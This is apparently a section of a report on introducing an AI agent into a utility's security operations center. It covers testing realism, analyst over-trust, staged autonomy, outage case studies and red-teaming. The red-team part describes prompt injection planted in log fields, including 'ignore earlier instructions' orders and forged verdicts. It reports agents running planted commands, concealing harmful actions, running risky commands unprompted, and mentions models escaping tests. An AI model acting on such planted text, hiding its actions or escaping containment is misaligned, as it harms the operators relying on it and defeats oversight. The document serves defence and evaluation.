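Airports use this method to test the people who screen baggage. Software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags and records how often screeners notice it. At many airports, EU rules require retraining for screeners who score below a minimum. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from one European airport. By their ratings, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed something no attacker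 would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons among loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons in a bag.

A screener who learns to recognise flaws in the test images can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Similarly, an agent might recognise a planted attack from a newly created account or from steps that follow too neatly. The team should report results for planted and real attacks separately. If the agent catches 99% of the planted attacks but only 90% of the real ones that analysts found, the planted attacks are probably too easy.

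### Reviewers who trust the agent too much

A Microsoft experiment shows why reviewers should work without seeing the agent's verdict. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts each sort 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added one to each queue by giving a malicious email a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation. Only the group working openly with the agent could see these.

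Analysts working with the agent missed 46% of these emails, while analysts working without it missed 17%. Bono had warned the first group that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. The agent's false alarms had no clear effect, since the two groups wrongly flagged 54% and 48% of the harmless emails that it had labelled malicious. Part of the difference in misses may come from the order of the emails, because the group with the agent saw the suspicious ones first and the other group saw the emails in random order.

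Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent considers harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that the results support this, because analysts who see such a verdict mostly agree with it, so their review adds little. But analysts working without the agent caught 83% of the malicious emails that it had judged harmless. That is a good reason to have people check a sample of closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

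Over-trust, or automation bias, also appears outside security. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts made 560 AI-assisted assessments of tissue samples. They changed their judgment to follow the AI in 67 of them, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Rechecking a closed alert takes more effort than accepting it, so the same could happen in a SOC.

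Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Nearly all gave over-reliance the highest rating, mainly because it leads to missed attacks. One manager described how people come to trust a tool that works and then "skip the review, because it's easier". A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check the output. These are opinions and recollections, but they suggest that a short pilot could underestimate over-trust, which may grow with months of good results.

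Reviewers are less likely to defer to the AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same technique can make people rely on AI too little. In shadow running, analysts already decide first. If the utility later lets them see the agent's verdicts, it can plant false ones, as Bono did, and measure how many the analysts catch.

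### What reuse, agreement and saved time measure

Pilots often report how much people used the system, partly because usage is easy to count. In a 14-month study by Banstola and colleagues, two University of South Florida researchers worked as analysts in a security operations center (SOC) and designed an assistant around the work they saw. Other analysts used it in the last four months of the study. The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets (the SOC's records of individual alerts). Six analysts handled these tickets, and three of them handled 100 of the 108.

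| What the analyst did | Tickets out of 108 |
|---|---|
| Reused at least part of the assistant's text | 98 (91%) |
| Reached the same verdict | 72 (67%) |
| Kept the recommended action | 74 (69%) |

Unlike in shadow running, the analysts read the assistant's draft before deciding. The table therefore shows what they were willing to use, and Banstola and colleagues write that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy.

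Reuse depended heavily on presentation. In the first four weeks, analysts used the assistant on only three tickets. The researchers then added screenshots of the web pages and logs behind each finding, and in the last four weeks analysts used it on nearly half of the SOC's tickets, although its investigations had not changed. Analysts also reused more text when they had written the assistant's instructions themselves, with a median of 98.2% compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. Reuse rates do not measure accuracy, because a wrong report in the preferred layout would have been just as easy to reuse.

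Agreement is no better as a measure of misses. The published counts imply that the assistant called 38 alerts harmless and that analysts accepted all 38 verdicts. The verdicts may all have been right, or the analysts may have accepted false reassurance, as many did in Bono's experiment. Nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently. Even if an independent review had found no errors in the 38 verdicts, the error rate could still be as high as 7.6%.

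Disagreement does not prove that the agent was wrong, either. The assistant was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. In 15 of those 26, a computer had used a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a machine reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at this university often set up such tunnels, but the assistant lacked this information. A pilot is a good way to find such gaps. But intruders use these tunnels too, so the utility should not teach its agent to close every similar alert without checking some of them.

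The three heaviest users appeared to save 30–50% of their time, but that figure rests on their own estimates. One took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket with the assistant and had estimated 15 minutes for a usual ticket without it. Another took 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the records show no clear saving. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower, but analysts also chose which tickets to give it and may have picked easier ones.

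Even accurate timing would not show whether the decisions were right, because people also save time by checking less. Bono calculated what would happen if the agent missed a fifth of malicious emails and a fifth of its "malicious" verdicts were wrong. Analysts would still find about five times as many malicious emails per minute as without it, mostly because they would no longer read the emails it had closed.

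Singh and colleagues studied a longer period of use, though of a simpler tool. Over ten months in 2023 and 2024, 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4, which had no access to the company's systems. The number of monthly users rose from 4 to a peak of 25. About 31% of the queries were about commands, mostly asking what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues did not measure accuracy or speed and could not say whether decisions improved. The growing use suggests that analysts found the model helpful as a reference, but this is poor evidence that an agent can close alerts on its own.

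For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months in a multinational company's SOC. Analysts there moved from scepticism to regular use as the researchers adapted the tools to their work. This is evidence that the tools fit the job, which a buyer needs, but the utility has to measure misses separately.

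### Rare attacks and actions never taken

The pilot gives the utility realistic workload figures, such as how many alerts the agent would send to analysts on a Monday morning and how long it takes when the log system is busy. It also tests the agent on local routines that a sandbox leaves out. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly encrypted backups as possible data theft.

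The gate for isolating office laptops requires 2,995 harmless alerts, which arrive in about two days. The team should still spread the sample over the whole pilot, because the same nightly scan can raise the same alert every night.

Rare attacks may not appear during the pilot. If a certain kind of intrusion hits the utility once a year on average, there is about a 91% chance that none will occur in any given five weeks. Testers can plant attacks to cover some of the missing cases, but only with techniques they know.

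The pilot also cannot show the effects of actions that nobody takes. If the agent records that it would isolate the maintenance planner's laptop, the laptop stays connected, so nobody learns whether isolation would have stopped the intruder or cut off the on-call engineer's fault messages. If an analyst isolates the laptop an hour later, after moving the messaging program elsewhere, a good result would be due to the analyst's preparation.

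Analysts' actions also change which alerts the agent sees next. Suppose the agent would have closed the first alert of an intrusion, but an analyst investigates and removes the intruder that afternoon. The shadow record shows one missed alert. With the agent in charge, the intruder might have stayed for weeks. The intruder might then have set off later alerts that the agent would have caught, or might have reached the plant network without setting off any more.

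## Widening the system's authority step by step

Shadow running can't show what happens when the agent disconnects a real laptop from the live network. To find out, the utility has to let the agent act, starting where a mistake would do the least harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call this graduated autonomy.

### Three steps

At the first step, the agent asks to isolate a computer, and an analyst approves or refuses the request. Approved isolations take effect, so the team can see how they affect employees' work. Analysts may start approving requests without reading them, so the team occasionally inserts one that they should refuse. At the second step, the agent may isolate any of 20 spare and training-room laptops without approval, and at the third, any of the 400 office laptops. It may not isolate the computers that run the pumps at any step.

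| | Approved actions | A few low-value laptops | All office laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any office laptop, once an analyst approves | 20 laptops without approval; the other 380 still need it | All 400 without approval |
| Rate limit | 6 requests an hour | 2 isolations an hour, 3 laptops offline at once | 5 isolations an hour, 10 laptops offline at once |
| Stop rule | Any isolation without approval | Any needless isolation, or a laptop that staff can't reconnect within 10 minutes | Two needless isolations in four weeks, or one failed reconnection |
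| Rollback | Staff reconnect the laptop, and the agent returns to shadow running | Staff reconnect the laptop, and the agent asks for approval again | Staff reconnect the laptop, and the agent asks for approval again |
| Who decides to start this step | Head of the SOC | Head of the SOC and the manager responsible for the laptops | Operations director, on written evidence from the SOC |

The utility chose these figures itself. It considered reconnecting laptops automatically after an hour, but a timer would also reconnect infected ones.

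A rule outside the agent enforces the scope and rate limits, and must check the agent's permission at every command. The six agencies warn that software that checks only at start-up may keep using a permission that is no longer valid. An order to stop the agent might then have no effect until the next restart.

Any analyst on shift should be able to stop the agent, but giving it more authority should require the agreement of someone whose service would suffer from its mistakes. An engineer writing for TechRadar argues that one named person should be able to cut off an AI security tool without convening a committee, and that staff should rehearse this before the tool sees sensitive data. The utility also needs enough staff to take the work back. If it has given up its night shift because the agent covers those hours, nobody can safely stop the agent overnight.

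The third step's stop rule allows for an occasional error. At 20 isolations a week, an agent that is wrong in 0.1% of isolations would trigger the rule in 0.3% of four-week periods, an agent that is wrong in 1% would trigger it in 19%, and an agent that is wrong in 5% would trigger it in 91%, so the rule would usually take more than four weeks to catch an agent with a 1% error rate.

The agent's authority to close alerts can expand in the same sequence, one kind of alert at a time. An employee whose laptop goes offline calls the help desk, but nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert. The stop rule for closures therefore has to rely on planted attacks and on rechecks of closed alerts, which continue as long as the agent is closing alerts.

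### Twenty isolations a week

The pilot's gate for laptops limited needless isolations per harmless alert, but it still allows almost ten a week. If the agent isolates 20 laptops a week, nearly half could be needless. The utility would also like fewer than one isolation in 1,000 to be wrongful. Showing this takes 2,995 isolations without a wrongful one, by the earlier formula. At 20 a week, that would take nearly three years, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

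The second step adds little to the count, because if isolations are spread evenly over the 400 laptops, the 20 low-value ones account for only one a week. The approved requests are more useful, since about 60 correct requests after three weeks would rule out a wrongful rate of 5%, and 300 after 15 weeks would rule out 1%. The team also has to include requests that analysts refused, because those show the agent's errors.

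A cap on damage lets the utility go ahead without the missing data. Suppose 5% of isolations are wrongful, so the agent cuts off one healthy laptop a week. If the employee calls within half an hour and staff reconnect the laptop within ten minutes, the utility loses at most 40 minutes of one person's work. It can accept that whether the true rate is 5% or 0.1%. If a fault makes the agent isolate every machine it sees, the hourly limit stops it after five laptops, and it has to ask again before isolating more. Without the limit, the fault could take all 400 laptops offline in minutes.

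Sandbox tests show that isolation can stop an intruder and that staff can undo it, but they leave the error rate unknown. Under the conservative Bayesian method described earlier, an assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the rate was below one in 10,000 would need 830 error-free isolations instead of 2,995. Collecting them would still take about ten months, and 59 error-free sandbox runs are far too few to justify that prior confidence.

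Quick reversal helps only after someone notices the mistake. It also can't restore what was lost in the meantime, so the reasoning about 40 lost minutes does not apply to the dosing computer. None of these measures reduces missed attacks. A cap may even help an intruder, who could infect five laptops as decoys to use up the hour's allowance before attacking a sixth. The system should therefore alert an analyst as soon as it reaches the cap.

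A year with few problems under the caps also doesn't justify removing them. If the agent isolated 200 laptops a week, the same 5% error rate would cut off ten healthy ones, so loosening a limit needs its own evidence.

### Releasing a new version to a few machines first

Suppliers keep changing their agents, and a change can invalidate what earlier steps established. It may also end the agent's certification. In a gradual release, a small group of machines, often called a canary group, gets the new version first. If nothing goes wrong for a set time, the supplier extends the release to a larger group.

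The waiting time depends on how often the new version errs. The earlier formula gives the number of decisions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and dividing it by the trial group's daily decisions gives the time. For a group that makes 2,000 decisions a day:

| The new version errs in | Decisions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1 | Under a minute |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 21 minutes |
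| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3.6 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14,978 | 7.5 days |

A supplier that waited only one day would have a 33% chance of seeing the rarest of these errors.

A larger trial group shortens the wait, but the version still makes about three errors on average in 15,000 decisions, however many machines share them. A small group limits how many machines a fault can strike at once, and how many errors occur while people are still working out what went wrong. Suppose all the supplier's customers together make 40,000 decisions a day. If staff take a day to recognise the problem, the trial group makes 0.4 further errors on average, compared with eight if everyone already has the new version.

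The calculation assumes that somebody recognises each error, so a week with no reported errors is little evidence that the system is closing alerts correctly unless people recheck the closed alerts. The trial group also has to resemble the rest of the machines. The utility's training-room laptops don't run the program that texts the on-call engineer, so a fault in how the system handles that program would first appear at the third step.

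The utility gets 10,000 alerts a week, too few to find rare errors on its own. A trial group handling a tenth of them would need about 15 weeks to reach 15,000 decisions. The utility would do better to let the supplier's other customers go first, if the supplier allows this.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a security company whose software runs on its customers' machines. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the software went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent out detection rules separately, as data files, so that it could respond quickly to new attack techniques, and these files did not go through the same stages.

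At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file of new rules that crashed the Windows machines that loaded it. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then, the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing it protected machines that came online afterwards but did not fix those that had already crashed. The company reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online as of 29 July.

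CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, although the software supplied only 20. In the tests, and in the four earlier releases of such rules, the 21st field accepted any value, so the software never tried to read the missing input. When one of the new rules required a particular value in that field, the software read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. An automated validator had passed the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

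CrowdStrike released the file partly because earlier files had worked. Those successes were weak evidence because they all occurred under the one condition that kept the fault hidden. The utility would make the same mistake if it treated a year of correct laptop isolations as evidence that the system would isolate servers correctly.

After the failure, CrowdStrike began testing every new set of rules and releasing it in stages. Each set goes first to a canary group and then to successively wider groups. At each stage, CrowdStrike waits for measurements and rolls the rules back if the results look bad. Customers can choose where and when they receive the rules, and the software now checks the number of inputs before it reads them. The Stack reported that many readers of the analysis noticed how little it covered the organisation in which so many controls failed together.

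The file contained pattern-matching rules, which CrowdStrike distinguishes from its AI models. But an agent's instructions and list of permitted actions are also data that a supplier can change in seconds without releasing new software, so changes to them need to be released gradually too.

### The Cloudflare failure of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had the same gap between software and data. One of its machine-learning models scores each web request by how likely it is to come from a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). The model reads a file listing the traits it uses. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to all its machines.

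On 18 November a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file exceeded the limit of 200 traits, and the software that routes traffic failed instead of keeping the previous file, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. On an older version of the software, traffic kept flowing but every request received a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real visitors too.

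Cloudflare had been introducing the database change gradually. At first only some servers had it, so the query, which ran every five minutes, could produce a good file or a bad one, and the whole network kept recovering and failing. This pattern led engineers to suspect an attack. The gradual rollout gave no protection, because each file still went to the whole network at once, and it made the fault harder to recognise. Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 UTC and restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

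A second failure followed on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it rolled out the protective change gradually. But an internal testing tool did not support the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. They used an established kill switch that had never been applied to that kind of rule, and this exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The failure affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for some 25 minutes.

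In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare promised to release configuration data the same way it releases software. Each team defines in advance which measurements count as success or failure, the order of release, and what to do if a step fails. A failed step triggers an automatic rollback. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that applies this method to configuration files. Its traffic software also keeps the last good file if it cannot read a new one. For one service, changes reach non-paying customers first and move more slowly through the most critical groups. Cloudflare still began more than 50 releases of that service in a week.

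Safety work can itself cause failures. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to a change, made as part of this same programme, that automated a risky manual task. The utility should therefore also release any new stop rule or rate limit gradually, starting on the spare laptops.

### The case against slow staging

Both companies had fast routes because attackers change their methods quickly and customers stay exposed while a new defence is limited to a trial group. AI has strengthened this argument. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked increase in such attacks since September, with AI making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. When it announced a national system of defensive agents, the NCSC warned that attackers could "move at machine speed", according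 to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the agency urged organisations to install patches within hours, which a 7.5-day trial would not allow.

The number of new patches adds to the pressure. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. If the utility tried out every patch for a week, it would leave many known flaws open at once.

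Some commentators conclude that defenders should let their own AI act freely. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026), for example, is subtitled "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. One obvious reason is that an attacker whose agent breaks a machine can try another, while a water utility whose agent breaks one may leave people without water.

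The evidence for haste is less clear than the warnings suggest. The NCSC found that the attacks since September exploited no new kinds of weakness, so most organisations would gain more from fixing known weaknesses than from giving an agent more authority. According to Martin, experts in early November had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. The NCSC reported an increase in attacks three weeks later, so this may already be changing, and organisations that wait for proof will act too late.

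The utility can compare the two risks directly. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *D* the damage an intruder does while the agent waits for approval, and *W* the cost of a needless isolation. Acting at once does less harm on average when:

p × D > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (D + W)

For an office laptop, waiting might do 20 times as much harm as a needless isolation. The agent should then act alone if the alert has more than about a 5% chance of being real. At the error rates from SIR-Bench, only 3.5% of the agent's escalations would be real, so isolating every escalated laptop would do more harm than waiting. For the dosing computer, a needless isolation might do 50 times as much harm as waiting, which raises the threshold to 98%. Speed is therefore a good reason to let an accurate agent isolate laptops on its own, but a poor reason to give it the same authority over the plant.

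### A tested emergency route

The utility can prepare a faster route in advance for three actions: blocking an internet address, isolating an office laptop and suspending contractors' remote access. The on-call manager opens the route, which raises the limit on isolating laptops from five to 20 an hour and lapses after four hours unless the manager renews it. Laptops that the agent has already isolated stay offline until someone checks them. The plant's shift supervisor also has to know when the route is open, because a contractor may be repairing a pump over the remote connection.

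Even on this route, a new blocking rule runs on five machines for ten minutes before it reaches the rest. Faults that affect almost every machine show up in that time. In both Cloudflare failures, automated checks detected the problem within about three minutes of the first widespread errors, so a ten-minute trial on a few machines would probably have caught both. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 decisions would still get through, which is why the list contains only actions that people can undo.

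Patches stay off the list because a faulty one can be hard to remove and many that pass automated checks are wrong. Reversible actions can give staff time to test a patch. For example, if news leaked of a critical flaw in the software behind the utility's customer website, staff could take the site offline for an afternoon while they try the supplier's patch on a copy.

Reconnecting one isolated laptop may take only ten minutes, but one person would need more than three hours to reconnect 20, so the rollback test has to cover the full emergency limit. Staff also need another way to reach their tools when the usual one fails. During Cloudflare's outages, its own security controls kept engineers from tools they needed for the repair. The company later set up backup access for 18 key services and rehearsed it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. The utility's drills should include an analyst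 whose own laptop the agent has just isolated. They should also cover every action on the list, because Cloudflare's kill switch had worked many times before it failed on a new kind of rule.

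## Red-team testing before and after release

A red team looks for mistakes that an attacker can deliberately cause an agent to make, while rate limits and stop rules contain the mistakes it makes by itself. The utility needs a red-team test before it gives the agent any authority, and has to repeat the test for as long as the agent is in use because attackers keep learning after the release.

### Attacks on the agent and attacks it should catch

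Testers can attempt an ordinary intrusion without being noticed, for example by copying files slowly while the nightly backups run. They can also target the agent itself by planting text in a log that causes it to close the alert. An agent that misses the slow copying needs better detection or more log sources, while one that follows the planted text needs protection against prompt injection. A single score for both tests would not show which fix is needed.

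An agent may miss an intrusion because of text aimed at it or because it is poor at recognising that kind of intrusion. To tell which, testers stage each intrusion twice, with and without the text. Suppose the agent wrongly closes 1 of 100 intrusions without the text and 12 of 100 with it. The text then accounts for about 11 of the 12 misses. If the agent closes 12 in both groups, it is poor at recognising those intrusions even without the text.

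Red-team tests also need to cover harmless activity, because some attackers want the agent to overreact. An attacker could forge signs of infection on a healthy laptop so that the agent isolates it, which would turn the utility's own security tool against its machines.

### Planning the test

The team writes the plan before the test, as it did with the gates. The utility might choose the following.

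| Part of the plan | The utility's choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent close the alert for a real intrusion, isolate a healthy laptop, or send a command to a pump computer |
| Knowledge | Testers know the product, its instructions and its defences |
| Access | At first only what an outsider can send, such as web requests, emails and failed logins; later also one office laptop |
| Budget | Four people for three weeks, and 20,000 automated attempts |
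| Rules of engagement | Attacks that could affect the plant run only on the copy of the network; the on-call manager can stop the test at any time; testers keep working attacks confidential |
| Success | A log outside the agent's control records the closure, isolation or command |
| Testers | Two outside specialists, an analyst who knows the utility's routines, and an engineer who runs the automated attacks |

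The hardest choice is how much to tell the testers about the system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings, attackers who see its answers with numerical scores, and attackers who see only the answers. It follows a long tradition in security of assuming that the attacker knows the design. The assumption is reasonable for a commercial agent, since an attacker may be able to buy a copy. Giving testers the design also saves time, because they have three weeks to learn what an intruder could work out over a year. But they will probably succeed more often than an ordinary outsider would, so the test report has to state what the testers knew.

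The rules of engagement have to cover automated attackers too. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic have already escaped from their tests, so the attacking software needs a sandbox as secure as the agent's.

Both sides need a definition of a successful attack that neither can dispute afterwards. Automated graders are fast but can be fooled. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. The utility should also check a sample of the attacks graded as failures, since a grader can overlook a success.

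### Attacks through log data

An attacker can plant text for the agent to read without breaking into anything. For example, the log records the username even when a login fails, so the attacker can put the text in the username of the same request that carries the attack.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well this works. Their attacker has no password and knows only that a language model reads the logs somewhere. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model, and it had three tasks: judging whether a log entry was malicious, summarising it and recommending a response. The researchers tried four kinds of planted text:

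- a plain order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim to come from someone in authority
- an imitation of the log's own structure, with a forged verdict
- an order made to look like encoded data

They combined these with four levels of defence, which made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones. An attack counted as successful if the model called the malicious entry harmless, played it down, left it out of the summary or advised doing nothing.

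The table gives the average over all texts and tasks, followed by the success rate of the best text for each task.

| Defence | Average | Best text, judging | Best text, summarising | Best text, recommending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labels marking log fields as untrusted | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and a filter for suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
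| Labels and a fixed choice of answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages make the system look safer than it is, because they include the plain orders, which rarely worked, and the fake encoding, which never did. An attacker would soon drop both. Against the most successful attack text for each task, the defence with the lowest average did slightly worse than the filter on two of the three tasks, although differences this small may be due to chance. The utility should base its gate on the most successful attack that testers find, not the average.

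The model did worst on summaries because a summary can mislead by omission. Without a defence, the forged structure misled the model in 96% of summaries, but no summary explicitly stated that the entry was harmless, so software that searched for such statements would have found nothing wrong. This matters at the utility if tier 2 analysts read the agent's summary instead of the logs.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that predicted the model's answers from earlier research. It predicted that plain orders would succeed 92% of the time against the undefended model when the task was judging entries, but none succeeded. Within each task, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was only 0.22 to 0.47. Such a simulator is useful for checking that the test software runs, but finding out how an agent responds requires testing the agent itself.

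The percentages may not apply to the utility, because the study tested one model on artificial logs, the attacker could not learn from failures, and the model could not take actions. However, an attacker would reach the utility's agent by the same route, and separate tests cover newer models and agents with tools.

### Agents that can act

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models access to cloud logs and to tools for running commands. The logs contained 32 planted texts, most of them disguised as routine repair instructions, and Shah tested each model on every text five times. The test software intercepted the commands so that none took effect.

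| Model | Ran the planted command when allowed to make fixes | Ran it when told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The same model could resist almost every attack as an adviser but fail half the time once it had permission to act. Red-team results from the shadow-running stage are therefore of little use in predicting how the agent will behave at the next stage, and the utility has to repeat the test each time it grants more authority. The utility also can't rely on telling the agent only to report instead of removing its permission to act, since Llama still ran the planted command in nearly a third of trials despite that instruction.

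Models that noticed an attack did not always respond safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the planted text in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the command in it, but in 31 trials it ran a different risky command of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from the planted command and ran the rest. Testers should score what the agent did and give no credit for a warning in its report.

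Shah's harmless logs were useful here too. Llama ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials that contained no attack. Without those logs, a tester would have blamed the attacker for behavior that occurred even without an attack.

Microsoft's filter detected 1 of the 32 texts when they were in a log and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. A vendor's demonstration with isolated sentences is therefore poor evidence that a filter will work on the utility's data.

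No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 160 trials, but Shah calculates that this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The trials used only 32 different texts, and if the model always responded the same way to the same text, that upper limit would rise to about 11%.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

Many evaluations run a fixed list of known attacks against every system. This takes few resources and lets evaluators compare systems. But developers can tune a defence until it stops everything on the list, whereas a real attacker studies the defence and looks for an attack it does not stop.

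Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences in this way. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team's automated attacks repeatedly propose texts, score the system's reactions and revise the most promising texts. In one version, a language model rewrites the texts, and in another, the attacking model learns from its scores. The researchers also held a competition for human attackers.

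Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence, Spotlighting, uses special symbols to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted. Fixed attacks beat it about 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, let through 71% of attacks. In an earlier paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

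These attackers had advantages that an intruder at a water utility would seldom have. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget, and their search against the filters could see each filter's confidence score. They also tested MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions. Attackers who knew MELON's design succeeded 95% of the time, and those who knew nothing about it succeeded 76% of the time, which suggests that secrecy helps but not enough to make the defence reliable. The researchers still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

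### Public competitions

Competitions bring in attackers with more varied ideas than a single team has. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large one in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for prizes worth $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. The UK institute and its US counterpart coordinated the judging, which used software for quick verdicts and human experts for appeals.

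Every model failed in every kind of task. Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when the instructions were hidden in outside data, which is the kind of attack that matters for log analysis, compared with 5.7% when they were typed directly to the agent. The researchers then replayed 4,700 strong attacks, and most agents broke their rules in nearly all the tasks within 10 to 100 tries per task.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user. Software checked the first condition, and a language model judged the second. Concealment matters in a SOC because an analyst may read only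 the agent's report.

Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to cause, so these rates are probably higher than an outsider would achieve. However, each attack had only one turn to work.

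The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the other models 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. If the utility can obtain only a few outside attacks, it should ask for some that defeated a strong model.

The competitions also supply new fixed lists, which go out of date too. Anthropic reports results of both kinds in its system card, or published test report, for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026. On a list of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% within 15 tries. For the coding tasks on the list, the success rate within 15 tries was 0.3%. But when Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 attempts at each of 40 other coding scenarios, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in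 31 of the 40 scenarios. When extra software inspected the incoming data, Shade succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

The scenarios differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Shade had also been trained on these 40 scenarios, but against earlier Claude models, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might have done better. Even without extra software, the older Claude Sonnet 5 resisted far better than Fable 5.1, with only 7 scenarios broken. The utility therefore can't assume a supplier's newer model will be harder to fool.

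### Success over repeated attempts

A rate of 0.5% per attempt sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts at 0.5% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

An attacker loses almost nothing by failing a thousand logins, so the team has to convert each per-attempt success rate into the probability that a whole campaign succeeds.

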